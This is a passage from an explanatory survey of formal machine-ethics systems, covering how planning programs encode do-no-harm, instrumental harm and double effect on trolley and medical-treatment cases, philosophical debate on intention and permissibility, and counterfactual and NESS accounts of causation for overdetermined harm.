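The Freiburg principles check for harm at the same point as "restore" does. Benninger suggests that do-no-harm should also rule out temporary avoidable harm, partly because allowing it is not very intuitive and because ruling it out could let a planner abandon harmful plans earlier. Lindner and colleagues keep the definition as it is and rely on the modeller to record such harm as a fact that stays true after the harm ends.

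This addition can change several verdicts at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operation has the label 0, health is worth 5 and illness −5, and the patient will stay ill without the operation. The operation hurts, but the pain is gone by the end. The final state contains no bad facts and has the highest available value, so operating passes all four principles. Now suppose the modeller adds the lasting fact "the patient has suffered", with a value of −1. Operating still passes the deontological principle, and also the utilitarian one, because 5 − 1 = 4 is better than −5. But it fails the do-no-harm and Asimovian principles, because the patient would not have suffered without the operation. Not operating also fails the Asimovian principle, because the operation would have cured the illness.

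## How do the systems tell harm used as a means from harm as a side effect?

Do-no-harm forbids both pulling the lever and pushing the man, but many people accept the first and reject the second. A common explanation is that someone who pushes the man uses him to save the five, whereas the death on the sidetrack doesn't help save them. To apply this distinction, a program needs a test for whether a harm is a means to the agent's goal.

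### Deleting an effect instead of an action

Lindner and colleagues consider a plan π whose final state sₙ satisfies a goal fact vₑ = dₑ. They call a fact vₘ = dₘ a means to vₑ = dₑ if and only if deleting the effect vₘ := dₘ from some subset of π's actions makes the plan end in a state where vₑ = dₑ does not hold.

The test for a means removes a single effect and checks whether part of the goal fails. The actions stay in the plan and keep their other effects, and the program skips any action that the removal makes impossible. The do-no-harm test also skips impossible actions, but it removes whole actions and checks whether a harm disappears.

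The tea-serving robot shows why the difference matters. Its announcement makes both Bob and Alice want tea. If we delete only the effect on Bob, the robot skips him and still serves Alice, so Bob's wish is a means to his own tea but not to hers. Deleting the whole announcement wouldn't show this, because then neither of them would want tea or get any.

In the workshop version of their paper, Lindner and colleagues use this example to argue against an earlier definition by Govindarajulu and Bringsjord. Under that definition, one effect is a means to another if some action has the first as a precondition and a later action produces the second. Because the robot serves Bob before Alice, Bob's wish for tea would count as a means to Alice having tea.

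### Why the test has to try every combination

The definition refers to a subset of the actions because several actions can have the same effect. Lindner and colleagues give two examples in which a simpler test would fail.

In one example, the goal is to make an object visible, and the plan switches on a lamp and lights a candle, either of which is enough to illuminate the room. In the other, the plan presses a toggle switch twice. Each press makes the fact "pressed" true, and an exogenous event then toggles the light and resets the switch. Suppose the light is off at the start and the goal is for it to be off at the end.

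| Delete the effect from | Lamp and candle: is the object visible? | Toggle switch: is the light off? |
|---|---|---|
| neither action | yes | yes |
| one action | yes | no |
| both actions | no | yes |

Testing every combination of deletions catches both the lamp-and-candle case and the switch case. Deleting the effect from one action at a time would miss the first, because whichever of the lamp and candle is left still produces the effect. Deleting it from all actions at once would miss the second, because pressing the switch twice leaves the light unchanged anyway.

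The toggle example also shows how broad the definition is. The two presses count as a means to the light being off only because one press without the other would have left it on. Calling them a means is odd, because the light would also have been off if nobody had touched the switch.

### The do-no-instrumental-harm principle

The do-no-instrumental-harm principle permits a plan if and only if no fact v = d that holds in sₙ and has u(v = d) < 0 is a means to any goal fact.

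Pulling the lever leaves one bad fact, the death of the man on the sidetrack. The action "pull" changes only the lever, so there is no death to delete from it. If the death is deleted from the effects of the trolley's advance, the trolley is still on the sidetrack and the five are still alive. The man's death is therefore a side effect, and pulling is permissible.

Pushing the man has the bad effect that he is dead on the track. If we delete this effect from "push", he stays on the bridge. The trolley's advance kills the five whenever he is on the bridge, so the plan no longer achieves its goal. His death is therefore a means, and pushing is impermissible.

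Doing nothing passes in both cases. The five die, so the agent doesn't reach its goal, and a harm cannot be a means to a goal that isn't reached.

The wording leaves two gaps. The first is that the final definition mentions only the effects of actions in the plan, while a preliminary definition in the workshop version also covered the effects of exogenous events. Suppose a bystander diverts a trolley towards a man because his body will stop it. His death is an effect of the trolley's advance, which is an exogenous event, and not of the bystander's action. Read literally, the final definition therefore leaves the program with nothing to delete, and the death would not count as a means even though the plan depends on hitting him.

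The other gap concerns harm that ends before the plan does. An interrogator might hurt a prisoner, obtain a code because the prisoner is in pain, and then stop. The pain is a means to getting the code, but the plan passes because the pain doesn't hold in the final state. Adding a lasting fact such as "the prisoner has suffered" solves this problem for the other principles, but not here. That fact is bad and holds at the end, but deleting it leaves the pain in place, so the interrogator still gets the code. The modeller would also have to make the prisoner's answer depend on the lasting fact.

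### Double effect as five conditions

The principle of double effect combines this rule with several others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces it to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence if the defender aims to save their own life and does not use excessive force. Lindner and colleagues turn later versions of the principle into five conditions, all of which a plan must meet.

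| Condition | Pulling the lever | Pushing the man |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The plan passes the deontological principle | met: the label is 0 | **not met**: the label is −1 |
| 2. At least one goal fact is good | met: the five alive, +5 | met: the five alive, +5 |
| 3. No goal fact is bad | met | met |
| 4. The plan passes do-no-instrumental-harm | met | **not met**: the death is a means |
| 5. The final state has a positive value, u(sₙ) > 0 | met: −1 + 5 = 4 | met: −1 + 5 = 4 |

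Pulling is permissible, but pushing is not. Lindner and colleagues point out that a program can output two reasons for rejecting the push, because pushing is bad in itself and it uses the man's death as a means. Either reason is enough, so if the modeller changed the label on pushing to 0, the plan would still be rejected for using the death as a means.

The condition on the balance of good and bad is the least faithful to the tradition. Lindner and colleagues describe it as requiring the plan to bring about more good than bad, but the formula adds up the values of all facts in the final state, including those the plan didn't affect. If the description also recorded ten people who had died elsewhere that morning, at −1 each, pulling the lever would end in a state worth −6, and double effect would forbid it. The utilitarian verdict would not change, because the ten deaths lower the value of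 every reachable state equally.

For the same reason, the condition is not strictly weaker than utilitarianism, although Lindner and colleagues call it a "weaker" form. When every reachable state has a negative value, the best plan satisfies the utilitarian principle but fails this condition.

The five conditions also don't compare a plan with its alternatives. But the *New Catholic Encyclopedia*, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, says that an agent who could attain the good effect without the bad one should do so. If the bystander could also pull a brake that saves all six people, pulling the lever would still meet all five conditions, but the utilitarian principle would forbid it.

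### A plan that passes do-no-harm and still uses harm

Lindner and colleagues construct a plan that passes do-no-harm but fails do-no-instrumental-harm. This is unexpected because do-no-instrumental-harm forbids only some of the harm that an agent causes, so it looks like a relaxed version of do-no-harm.

This story illustrates their abstract example. A lock opens at noon if two switches, p and h, are in the same position. Turning on h kills a man, and at noon the lock's mechanism turns h on in any case. Both switches are off at the start. The agent's plan is a single action that turns both on before noon, and the goal g is for the lock to open. The only label that matters is u(h = true) = −1.

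| Version of the plan | Just before noon | Final state | Is the man dead? | Is the lock open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete plan | p true, h true, g false | p true, h true, g true | yes | yes |
| Without the effect "h true" | p true, h false, g false | p true, h true, g false | yes | no |
| Without the action | p false, h false, g false | p false, h true, g true | yes | yes |

The do-no-harm test removes the action. The man still dies at noon without it, so his death was unavoidable and the plan passes. The do-no-instrumental-harm test removes only the effect "h true". The switches then don't match at noon and the lock stays shut, so the death counts as a means and the plan fails.

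Here the printed paper refers to deleting "h false" from the action. This must be a slip, because the action makes h true, and h is bad only when it is true.

The plan also passes the Asimovian principle, since nothing the agent could do would keep the man alive. So a plan can satisfy even the strictest rule about avoidable harm and still use harm as a means.

It is less clear that the man's death is a means here. The lock would have opened if the agent had done nothing, just as the light would have been off if nobody had touched the toggle switch. The death was necessary only because the same action had also turned on p. But the agent did kill the man earlier than he would otherwise have died, and the lock's opening then depended on his death. A rule against using people as means might reasonably forbid that, even though the killing gained nothing.

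### Six principles on two cases

The table adds do-no-instrumental-harm and double effect to the four earlier principles. Lindner and colleagues state the verdicts, except those marked with an asterisk, which follow from their definitions.

| | Switch: pull | Switch: do nothing | Footbridge: push | Footbridge: do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | permissible | permissible* | impermissible | permissible* |
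| Utilitarian | permissible | impermissible | permissible | impermissible |
| Do-no-harm | impermissible | permissible | impermissible | permissible |
| Asimovian | impermissible | impermissible | impermissible | impermissible |
| Do-no-instrumental-harm | permissible | permissible* | impermissible | permissible* |
| Double effect | permissible | impermissible* | impermissible | impermissible* |

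The deontological principle and do-no-instrumental-harm both distinguish between the two trolley cases. They agree in every column, but only the deontological principle depends on the label the modeller gave to pushing. Double effect also treats pulling and pushing differently, but only because it contains both principles.

Surprisingly, double effect rules out doing nothing. The final state is worth −4, so inaction fails the condition on the balance of good and bad. In the footbridge case, the agent may then neither push the man nor leave him alone. Philosophers who use double effect to explain why pushing is wrong do not normally conclude that refraining is also wrong, because they use the principle to decide when someone may cause harm. One could object that the definition isn't meant for the empty plan, since it describes sₙ as a goal state. In that case, double effect would not apply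 to inaction.

Exactly three implications hold among the six principles. A plan that passes the Asimovian principle also passes do-no-harm, and, by the definition of double effect, a plan that passes double effect also passes the deontological principle and do-no-instrumental-harm. Double effect does not imply do-no-harm, for example, because pulling the lever passes the first but fails the second. The plan with the two switches rules out the reverse implication.

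### Does the agent's goal bear on what is permissible?

Do-no-instrumental-harm and double effect both depend on the agent's goal, so changing only the goal can change the verdict on an act. Some philosophers think no correct principle can work like this.

Thomson (1991), in *Self-Defense*, describes a man called Alfred who wants his dying wife to die sooner. He buys what he thinks is poison, but it is the only cure for her illness. Thomson argues that he may give it to her, since she needs it to live. Suppose we encode the case with +1 for the wife alive, −1 for her dead and 0 for giving her the substance. If the goal is that she lives, the act meets all five conditions of double effect. If the goal is that she dies, the same act with the same result fails two of them, because the goal contains a bad fact and no good one.

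Thomson concludes that an act's permissibility doesn't depend on the intention behind it. Alfred is gravely at fault, but people can be at fault for doing something permissible, and they can also do something wrong without being at fault. She also imagines a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a town that contains both a munitions factory and a children's hospital. She argues that it would be strange to tell him that it depends on which of the two he would be aiming to destroy, as if he could find the answer by examining his own intentions.

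Scanlon, in *Intention and Permissibility*, argues that double effect appeals to people because they confuse using a moral principle to decide what to do with using it to assess how someone decided. An intention to harm may reveal a fault in the agent's reasoning without making the act wrong. He argues that the acts he discusses are impermissible because the expected benefit doesn't justify an exception to the rule against killing or the duty to give aid (Scanlon and Dancy). He leaves open whether intention matters in other cases.

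The Freiburg definition avoids part of this objection. To determine whether a harm is a means, the program needs the agent's goal and a description of what leads to what, but not the route by which the agent intends to reach the goal. Two pilots who drop the same bombs on the same town to win the war get the same verdict, even if they have different routes to victory in mind.

In a footnote, however, Thomson says that a purely causal reading of double effect has "no future at all". One of her examples suggests why. The bombs destroy both the factory and the hospital, and the enemy surrenders because of the children's deaths, not the lost munitions. She doubts that this route to victory could by itself make the bombing impermissible. Do-no-instrumental-harm would make it impermissible, because deleting the deaths would prevent the surrender. A defender of the formal rule could reply that an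 agent planning from an accurate description knows that the plan works only through the deaths and chooses it anyway.

Defenders of double effect also argue that rejecting it would call many common moral beliefs into question. In *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, McMahan (2009) observes that many moral beliefs that have been comparatively stable over time and across cultures seem to presuppose that intention can affect permissibility. One example is the belief that bombing civilians to spread terror is worse than bombing a factory while foreseeing the same number of civilian deaths.

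Moschella (2023), in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*, gives three reasons why the strictest moral rules should apply to what people intend:

- People shape their own character by what they choose, in a way that they don't by what they merely accept as a side effect.
- They control their choices completely, while the effects also depend on outside forces and on other people.
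- Nobody could obey an absolute ban on all harm, because every choice to pursue one good neglects another.

Thomson agrees that intentions reveal character but denies that this settles what is permissible, so the point about character will not persuade her. Moschella can connect character to permissibility because she works within natural law theory, which holds that acting morally means having a will that respects every basic human good. The point about impossible rules depends less on that theory, and the Asimovian principle illustrates it by permitting nothing in the trolley cases. But this point shows only that an absolute ban needs some limit. The do-no-harm principle sets one without mentioning the agent's goal, and an agent can always comply with it by doing nothing.

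The arguments against double effect are not conclusive either. In *It's Not the Thought that Counts*, Markoč (2016) agrees with Thomson and Scanlon that intentions don't affect permissibility, but he considers their main arguments flawed, including the argument that it would be odd to look inward at one's own intentions to decide whether an act is permissible. He thinks the best evidence for their shared view is that attempts to justify the opposite view have failed.

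Some philosophers have tried to keep double effect without making permissibility depend on the agent's actual state of mind. On their version, an act is permissible if someone could do it with a good intention, which would allow Alfred to give his wife the cure. Fruge (2018) rejects this version, arguing that nothing justifies favoring the good intentions an agent might have had.

Even people who accept double effect disagree about whether the push violates the rule on means. Moschella thinks it doesn't. The man's body stops the trolley, not his death, so someone who pushes him need not intend to kill him. She considers the push wrong because it is unfair to force him to stop the trolley. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the general difficulty the problem of closeness. Some harms are so close to the agent's means that it is hard to say whether they are part of those means. The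 problem does not appear in the Freiburg description of the footbridge case, because the single fact "dead on the track" covers both the body and the death. If the modeller recorded them as two facts and had the body stop the trolley, the five would survive even with the death deleted, so the death would count as a side effect.

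## What happens when eight principles judge the same three medical treatments?

In the trolley cases, the agent can only act or refrain, and the values of the outcomes are fixed. Berreby and colleagues (2017) built a case with three options and ran it under two theories of what is good. A doctor has three experimental treatments for a disease that is harrowing to live with, and gives one of them to a group of 100 patients.

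| | Cured | Killed | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 |

Gamma cures 20 patients directly. The other 30 recover only because they receive organs from the 30 patients who died, and without a transplant they would have died too.

The program simulates each treatment separately. Giving a treatment triggers automatic events that cure patients, kill them or leave them unchanged, and a single event covers all patients affected in the same way. Under Gamma, killing 30 patients creates the condition for curing 30 others, so the causal model records the deaths as a cause of those cures.

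### The eight rules

Let C(a) be the set of events that an action a causes, w(e) the weight of an event e, and W(a) the total weight of the events in C(a). Harmful events have negative weights. Each rule states when an action is impermissible and permits all other actions.

| Rule | An action a is impermissible if | Logical core |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on purely harmful acts | it has bad consequences and no good ones | C(a) contains a bad event and no good event |
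| Least bad consequence | its worst consequence is worse than the worst consequence of another option | min w(e) in C(a) < min w(e) in C(b), for some option b |
| Benefits against costs | it does more harm than good | W(a) < 0 |
| Act utilitarianism | another option is better overall | W(a) < W(b), for some option b |
| Rule utilitarianism | it falls under a general rule that does more harm than good | the sum of W(b) over all options b under the rule is < 0 |
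| Code of conduct | it causes a killing | C(a) contains a killing |
| Kant's end in itself | it affects people in a way that is not its aim | C(a) contains an event that involves people and is not an aim of a |
| Double effect | it is bad in itself, achieves something good by means of harm, or does more harm than good | a is bad; or a bad event in C(a) causes a good one; or W(a) < 0 |

Three of the principles need extra information from the modeller, who specifies that the doctor's aim is to cure, that the code of conduct prohibits killing, and that all three treatments fall under the general rule of giving "uncertain cures".

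Berreby and colleagues' version of double effect has no separate condition against intending the harm, because they equate using an event as a means with intending it. Its balance of good and bad counts only what the action causes, unlike the Freiburg version's.

### Two theories of the good

In the first run, the good consists in being helpful. Curing patients is helpful, killing them is the opposite, and leaving them unchanged is neither. All patients count equally, so W is the number of patients cured minus the number killed:

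- Alpha: 15 − 20 = −5
- Beta: 30 − 25 = 5
- Gamma: 50 − 30 = 20

In the second run, the good consists in respecting the right to life. An event that involves people is bad if it violates this right and good if it doesn't, so no such event is neutral. Patients left unchanged therefore count as good, just like patients who are cured. Berreby and colleagues give only the verdicts for this run, but the totals can be worked out from their rules:

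- Alpha: 15 + 65 − 20 = 60
- Beta: 30 + 45 − 25 = 50
- Gamma: 50 + 20 − 30 = 40

The table combines the two published sets of verdicts. "Yes" means the rule permits the treatment, and bold marks verdicts that differ between the two theories.

| | Alpha (helpfulness) | Beta (helpfulness) | Gamma (helpfulness) | Alpha (right to life) | Beta (right to life) | Gamma (right to life) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
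| Ban on purely harmful acts | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Least bad consequence | yes | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Benefits against costs | **no** | yes | yes | **yes** | yes | yes |
| Act utilitarianism | **no** | no | **yes** | **yes** | no | **no** |
| Rule utilitarianism | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Code of conduct | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Kant's end in itself | no | no | no | no | no | no |
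| Double effect | **no** | yes | no | **yes** | yes | no |

Under helpfulness, each treatment is the only one that some principle permits. Alpha kills the fewest patients, so only Alpha satisfies the principle of least bad consequence. Gamma has the highest total utility, so act utilitarianism permits only Gamma. The principle of double effect permits only Beta.

All four changes under the right to life come from the patients whose illness stays the same. Everyone who survives now counts as +1 and everyone who dies as −1, so the total for 100 patients is 100 minus twice the number of deaths. Act utilitarianism therefore chooses the treatment with the fewest deaths, as the principle of least bad consequence does, regardless of how many patients are cured.

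This is hard to accept as a theory of what a doctor should aim for. A drug that cured all 100 patients would score 100, the same as a placebo that cured nobody. If the doctor could also withhold treatment, and the program recorded this as leaving all 100 patients unchanged, act utilitarianism would permit only that option.

In their 2018 French version, Berreby and colleagues abandoned this definition. They decided that a good event must restore a condition that a right protects, as a cure restores health, or prevent something bad, and that not violating a right isn't enough.

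They did not rerun the medical case with the new definition, but its effect is easy to work out. If life is the only right, the cures no longer count as good, because the patients they help were already alive. The totals become −20, −25 and −30. Act utilitarianism still permits only Alpha, but four other principles now reject every treatment: the ban on purely harmful acts, benefits against costs, rule utilitarianism and double effect. Adding a right to health with the same weight brings back the totals −5, 5 and 20. The verdicts therefore depend on the choice between rights and values, on which rights the modeller includes, and on what counts as respecting them.

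### How bad is a death compared with a cure?

Both 2017 runs assume that one death is exactly as bad as one cure is good. This is a strong assumption, since the disease is described as hard to live with rather than fatal. The 2018 version has separate weights for doing good and doing harm, because many people think doing harm is worse than failing to do good. But Berreby and colleagues set both weights to 1 in the medical case.

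If a death counted one and a half times as much as a cure under the helpfulness theory, Beta's total would fall to 30 − 37.5 = −7.5, and double effect would no longer permit any treatment. Gamma's total would still be positive, at 50 − 45 = 5, so act utilitarianism would still choose it. If a death counted four times as much, the totals would be −65 for Alpha and −70 for both Beta and Gamma, and act utilitarianism would switch to Alpha. Beta's status as the only treatment double effect permits is therefore much more sensitive to the weight given to deaths than the utilitarian choice of Gamma is.

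### Why some verdicts stay the same

The principle of double effect rules out Gamma under both theories, even though Gamma's total is positive under both and giving a treatment is not bad in itself. Killing 30 patients causes the cure of 30 others, and both theories count the killing as bad and the cure as good, so Gamma achieves something good by means of harm.

Alpha and Beta also kill patients, but none of their cures depends on a death, so the balance of good and bad determines whether double effect permits them. Beta's total is positive under both theories. Alpha's verdict changes because its total rises from −5 under one theory to 60 under the other.

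In the printed code, the balance condition in double effect mistakenly refers to the rule "benCosts" as "benefitsCosts". If the code were run as printed, the condition would never apply, and double effect would permit Alpha under helpfulness. The published verdicts follow the intended rule.

The code of conduct forbids all three treatments because each kills someone. It doesn't use weights, so neither the number of cures nor the theory of the good can change the result. It would permit withholding treatment, but the doctor in this case doesn't have that option.

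All three treatments are impermissible under the program's Kantian rule because the doctor aims only to cure, and the treatments also kill. The program also counts patients who stay ill as involved, and leaving them ill isn't the doctor's aim either, so a treatment that cured 99 patients and had no effect on the last one would be impermissible even though it harmed nobody. The 2018 version avoids this by counting people as involved, by default, only in events that are bad for them.

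### Comparing options or judging each one alone

Berreby and colleagues divide the rules into "relative" ones, which compare options, and "independent" ones, which judge each option alone.

The 2018 version describes a hypothetical treatment, Eta, that cures some patients and kills nobody. If Eta became available, the principle of least bad consequence would no longer permit Alpha, even though Alpha itself had not changed. The principle of benefits against costs would not change its verdicts on Alpha, Beta or Gamma.

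Relative rules can permit more than one action, because two options can tie for best. Berreby and colleagues wrote in 2017 that these rules permit exactly one, but their 2018 version allows for ties. Rule utilitarianism checks only the sum for the general rule, not which option is best. Under the helpfulness rule, this sum is −5 + 5 + 20 = 20, so even Alpha passes, because of Gamma. In 2018, the group sorted the treatments by how they had been tested, which put Alpha under a different general rule from the other two. Alpha then failed because only its own total of −5 counted.

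The 2018 version therefore adds a second distinction, between rules that permit the best available option and rules that set a fixed standard.

| | Judges each option alone | Compares options |
|---|---|---|
| Sets a fixed standard | ban on purely harmful acts, benefits against costs, code of conduct, Kant's end in itself, double effect | rule utilitarianism |
| Permits the best available | – | least bad consequence, act utilitarianism |

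The code of conduct and the Kantian rule reject all three treatments, which they can do because they judge each treatment against a fixed standard. A rule that permits the best available option always permits at least one.

The distinction also matters when the theory of the good changes. In a further run, Berreby and colleagues added respect for the dead as a second value, which transplants violate. This changes only Gamma's total, which falls from 20 to −10 because of its 30 transplants. But two verdicts on Beta also change. Act utilitarianism now permits Beta, because its total of 5 has become the highest. Rule utilitarianism now rejects it, because Beta and Gamma fall under the same general rule and their totals add up to −5. Under the independent rules, all verdicts on Beta stay the same.

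More recent work from the same laboratory uses a similar distinction for lies and other statements. In *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts*, Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026) call an evaluation "local" if it needs only the choices the agent made and their consequences, and "global" if it also needs what else the agent could have done. A program can evaluate locally while it generates each decision, but to evaluate globally it needs an extra layer that represents all the situations to be compared.

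A rule about outcomes can be local, and a rule about duty can be global. Benefits against costs considers only outcomes, but it is local because it never compares options. Icard and colleagues formalise two versions of a view they attribute to the philosopher Benjamin Constant, that honesty is a duty with exceptions. One version excuses a lie if the listener doesn't deserve the truth, which is a local condition. The other excuses it if honesty would have had worse consequences, which is a global one.

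They test both versions on Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which a prisoner lies to his interrogators about where his comrade is hiding. Both versions permit the lies. The researchers then replace the interrogators with a friend who has a private motive to kill the comrade but isn't a murderer by nature. The local version now forbids lying, because the friend hasn't forfeited the right to the truth, while the global version still permits it.

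### Three options and one case

One disagreement proves that two rules are different, but agreement on a single case doesn't prove that they are the same. The ban on purely harmful acts and rule utilitarianism agree on every treatment under both theories of the good, but only because each treatment cures someone and the three totals add up to a positive number. Icard and colleagues' two versions of Constant's view also agreed until the listener changed.

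Researchers have to argue from the definitions to show that one rule is always at least as strict as another. Berreby and colleagues stated two such results in 2018. Any action that double effect permits also passes the benefits-against-costs rule, because double effect includes that rule as a condition. Any action that passes the benefits-against-costs rule also satisfies the ban on purely harmful acts, because an action with only bad consequences has a negative total. Both results hold for any set of options, as long as the description and the theory of the good stay the same.

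Berreby and colleagues say they designed the case to separate the approaches, so it is weak evidence of how often the principles would disagree in a real hospital. The number of deaths and the net gain under helpfulness both increase from Alpha to Gamma, so minimising deaths leads to Alpha and maximising the net gain leads to Gamma. Three treatments allow eight possible combinations of verdicts, and the ten rules in the 2018 version produce seven of them. One of the seven comes only from an extra code of conduct that bans transplants.

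How much the eight rules disagree about the same case depends on the theory of the good. In the 2017 paper, they produce six different combinations of verdicts under helpfulness, but only four under the right to life. Part of the apparent disagreement between principles therefore comes from the theory of the good they share.

The medical case also can't reveal a problem with adding up good and bad. LIP6's *Qualification et quantification du Bien et du Mal* (2021), a proposal for a doctoral project at the Paris group's laboratory, warns that a simple sum can justify concentrating all the misery on a few people. Each patient in the medical case is cured, killed or left unchanged, so the same total harm can't be spread more or less evenly. Berreby and colleagues mention an alternative that adds up the effects on each person separately, then judges an option by how the worst-off person fares.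 By that rule, all three treatments would be equally good, since someone dies under each.

LIP6 proposes building an open collection of realistic cases on which researchers could compare ways of measuring good and bad. It suggests starting with medical ethics, where there is already detailed criticism of measures such as quality-adjusted life years, which combine length of life and health.

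## Who has caused the harm when several causes are at work?

In the medical case, the doctor was the only agent, so nobody else could have helped cause the deaths. In other cases, harm often has several causes, which may be the actions of different people. A rule against causing harm then needs an account of causation to determine whose plan a harm counts against. In the Paris framework, even rules that weigh good against bad need such an account, because they add up only the events that an action causes.

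Sarmiento and colleagues argue that machine ethics has mostly avoided the hardest cases, those of overdetermination, although pollution and economic loss are often overdetermined. They use the legal scholar Richard Wright's definition, under which a harm is overdetermined if something other than the act would have been enough to produce it. The act may have preempted the other factor by taking effect first, or the two may have produced the harm together.

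### Two factories on one lake

Their main example is a village that draws its drinking water from a river flowing out of a lake. The village waterworks can treat the water only while pollution stays below a threshold. Two factories discharge wastewater into the lake. One makes connected speakers, and the other makes life-saving medicine for k patients. The medicine factory normally cleans its wastewater first, but its treatment plant has been out of order since the start of the month. Each factory's discharge alone is now enough to reach the threshold.

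In the preemption version, the speaker factory starts production a few hours before the medicine factory. In the simultaneous version, they start at the same time. In both versions, pollution reaches twice the threshold and the village has no water.

| Event | Type | Occurs when | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch speakers | action | the operator chooses | jobs, speaker wastewater |
| Launch medicines | action | the operator chooses | medicine for k patients, medicine wastewater |
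| Discharge | exogenous | there is speaker wastewater, or medicine wastewater and a broken treatment plant | the lake is above the threshold |
| Waterworks failure | exogenous | the lake is above the threshold | the village has no water |

### The counterfactual test

Under the simplest counterfactual test, which lawyers call the "but-for" test, an act caused an injury if and only if the injury would not have occurred but for the act. If either the speaker factory or the medicine factory had stayed idle, the other would still have cut off the village's water. By this test, neither launch caused the harm in either version, which is hard to believe.

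Halpern and Pearl's definition of causation repairs the test by letting us hold some facts fixed while we imagine that the act didn't happen. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) gives the example of Suzy, who shatters a bottle with a rock. Billy would have thrown his own rock if she hadn't. If we remove Suzy's throw but hold fixed the fact that Billy didn't throw, the bottle stays whole, so her throw was a cause.

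Sarmiento and colleagues object that this imagined situation breaks the rules of the model, in which Billy throws whenever Suzy doesn't. They quote a talk in which Halpern admitted this and said that he and his colleagues had tried many other definitions. Versions of the approach also differ in which facts one may hold fixed. Sarmiento and colleagues want an account of causation that involves no such choices.

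### Causing, enabling, preventing and excluding

In their 2018 work on causality, Berreby and colleagues start from the chain of events that actually occurred. They distinguish four relations between an earlier event and a later one. Which relation applies depends on whether the later event is exogenous or is someone's choice to act or not to act.

| The earlier event | Later event is exogenous | Later event is a choice |
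|---|---|---|
| makes a precondition of the later event true | causes | enables |
| removes a precondition, so the later event can't occur | prevents | excludes |

In Berreby and colleagues' model, if John harms Sam, John causes the harm. If John tells Pat where Sam is and Pat harms Sam, John enables Pat's action and Pat causes the harm. Causation passes along a chain of exogenous events but stops at another person's decision. Among legal theorists, Hart, Honoré and Moore hold that someone who merely enables another person's wrong has not caused it, while Gardner holds that an accomplice has. Adding one rule switches the model to Gardner's view, so that whoever enables an act also causes what the act causes.

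An action prevents a later event only if the event would otherwise have happened. Stopping a car doesn't prevent a collision if there was nobody on the road, so removing one precondition counts as preventing the event only if all the others hold.

Any of these relations can start with an omission. Berreby and colleagues tie each omission to a specific action, so a person who does nothing usually omits many things at once. If the operator of the medicine factory could have repaired the treatment plant, the failure to repair it is one of the causes of any pollution that follows. The do-no-harm principle, by contrast, always permits doing nothing.

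A causal chain doesn't show what else could have happened, so Berreby and colleagues add four questions about alternatives.

| Property | Question | Example in which the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual validity | If only this choice had been different, would the outcome have been absent? | A drunk driver would not have crashed if he had stayed at home |
| Cruciality | Was this choice the only one that could have led to the outcome? | Only a man's doctor could have noticed his drug use early, and she didn't |
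| Extrinsic necessity | Without this choice, would the outcome have occurred whatever anyone did? | If I hadn't pocketed the money on the floor, someone else would have |
| Elicited necessity | Did this choice make the outcome unavoidable? | A cook lights an oven and leaves, knowing that nobody else can turn it off |

To check counterfactual validity, the program reverses one choice and reruns the scenario. For the other properties, it generates every possible combination of choices from that point on. The results of these checks constrain one another. For example, an outcome that was certain to occur anyway can't depend counterfactually on the choice.

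Extrinsic necessity tends to reduce responsibility, and the other three properties tend to increase it. But a gang member who commits a murder cannot excuse himself by pointing out that another member would have done it.

Under these definitions, the loss of water in the preemption version does not depend counterfactually on the speaker factory's launch, because the medicine factory launches later anyway. The speaker factory's launch isn't crucial either. But the loss is not extrinsically necessary, since the medicine operator could also have stayed idle. The speaker factory's launch turns this avoidable loss into an unavoidable one, which strengthens responsibility according to Berreby and colleagues.

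The medicine factory is harder for Berreby and colleagues' account. Their program counts an event as a cause of a fact if the fact is one of the event's effects and holds afterwards. It does not check whether the fact was already true, so a discharge into a lake already above the pollution threshold would also count as a cause of the lake being above it. The program also allows only one choice at a time, which rules out the simultaneous version. Berreby and colleagues left preemption and overdetermination to later work.

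### The NESS test

Sarmiento and colleagues use Wright's NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test. Under this test, a condition caused a consequence if and only if it was a necessary element of a set of actual earlier conditions that was sufficient for the consequence. Without the condition, the set must no longer be sufficient, but the consequence might still have occurred because of another set.

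Their version for action descriptions works backwards from the harm:

1. Find a smallest set of facts that holds at the time and is enough to make the condition true. If the condition has the form "A or B" and both hold, each gives its own set.
2. For each fact in the set, find the event that made it true. The fact must have been false just before the event and must have stayed true ever since.
3. If that event was exogenous, repeat the search for the condition that triggered it. Stop at an agent's action or at a fact that was true from the start.

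For a single fact l that holds at time t*, an event e at time t is a direct cause if and only if

S(t) ⊭ l, S(t) ▷ {e} ⊨ l, and S(t′) ⊨ l for every t′ with t < t′ ≤ t*,

where S(t) is the state at time t, ⊨ means "makes true", and S(t) ▷ {e} is the state that results from e.

The simultaneous version runs as follows:

| Time | New facts | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the treatment plant is broken (from the start) | both launches |
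| 1 | wastewater from both factories | discharge |
| 2 | the lake is above the threshold | waterworks failure |
| 3 | the village has no water | – |

The village has no water because the waterworks failed, and they failed because the discharge took the lake above the threshold. The speaker wastewater was sufficient for the discharge, and so was the medicine wastewater together with the broken treatment plant. Both conditions held at time 1. The NESS causes at the start of the chain are therefore the two launches and the broken plant.

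In the preemption version, the speaker factory's discharge has already taken the lake above the threshold when the medicine wastewater arrives. The medicine launch helps to trigger a second discharge, but that discharge makes no new fact true, so the causal chain from the medicine launch ends there. Of the two launches, only the speaker launch is a cause of the harm. This result depends on the description, which records only whether the lake is above the threshold and so leaves out that the second discharge doubles the pollution.

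An earlier act is not always the only cause of a harm. Sarmiento and colleagues describe a person strapped to electrodes in a circuit with three parallel switches. Closing any one of them completes the circuit if the voltage source is on. Switch 1 is closed at the start. One agent opens it while another closes switch 2. In the next step, someone closes switch 3 while someone else turns on the source, and the person gets a shock.

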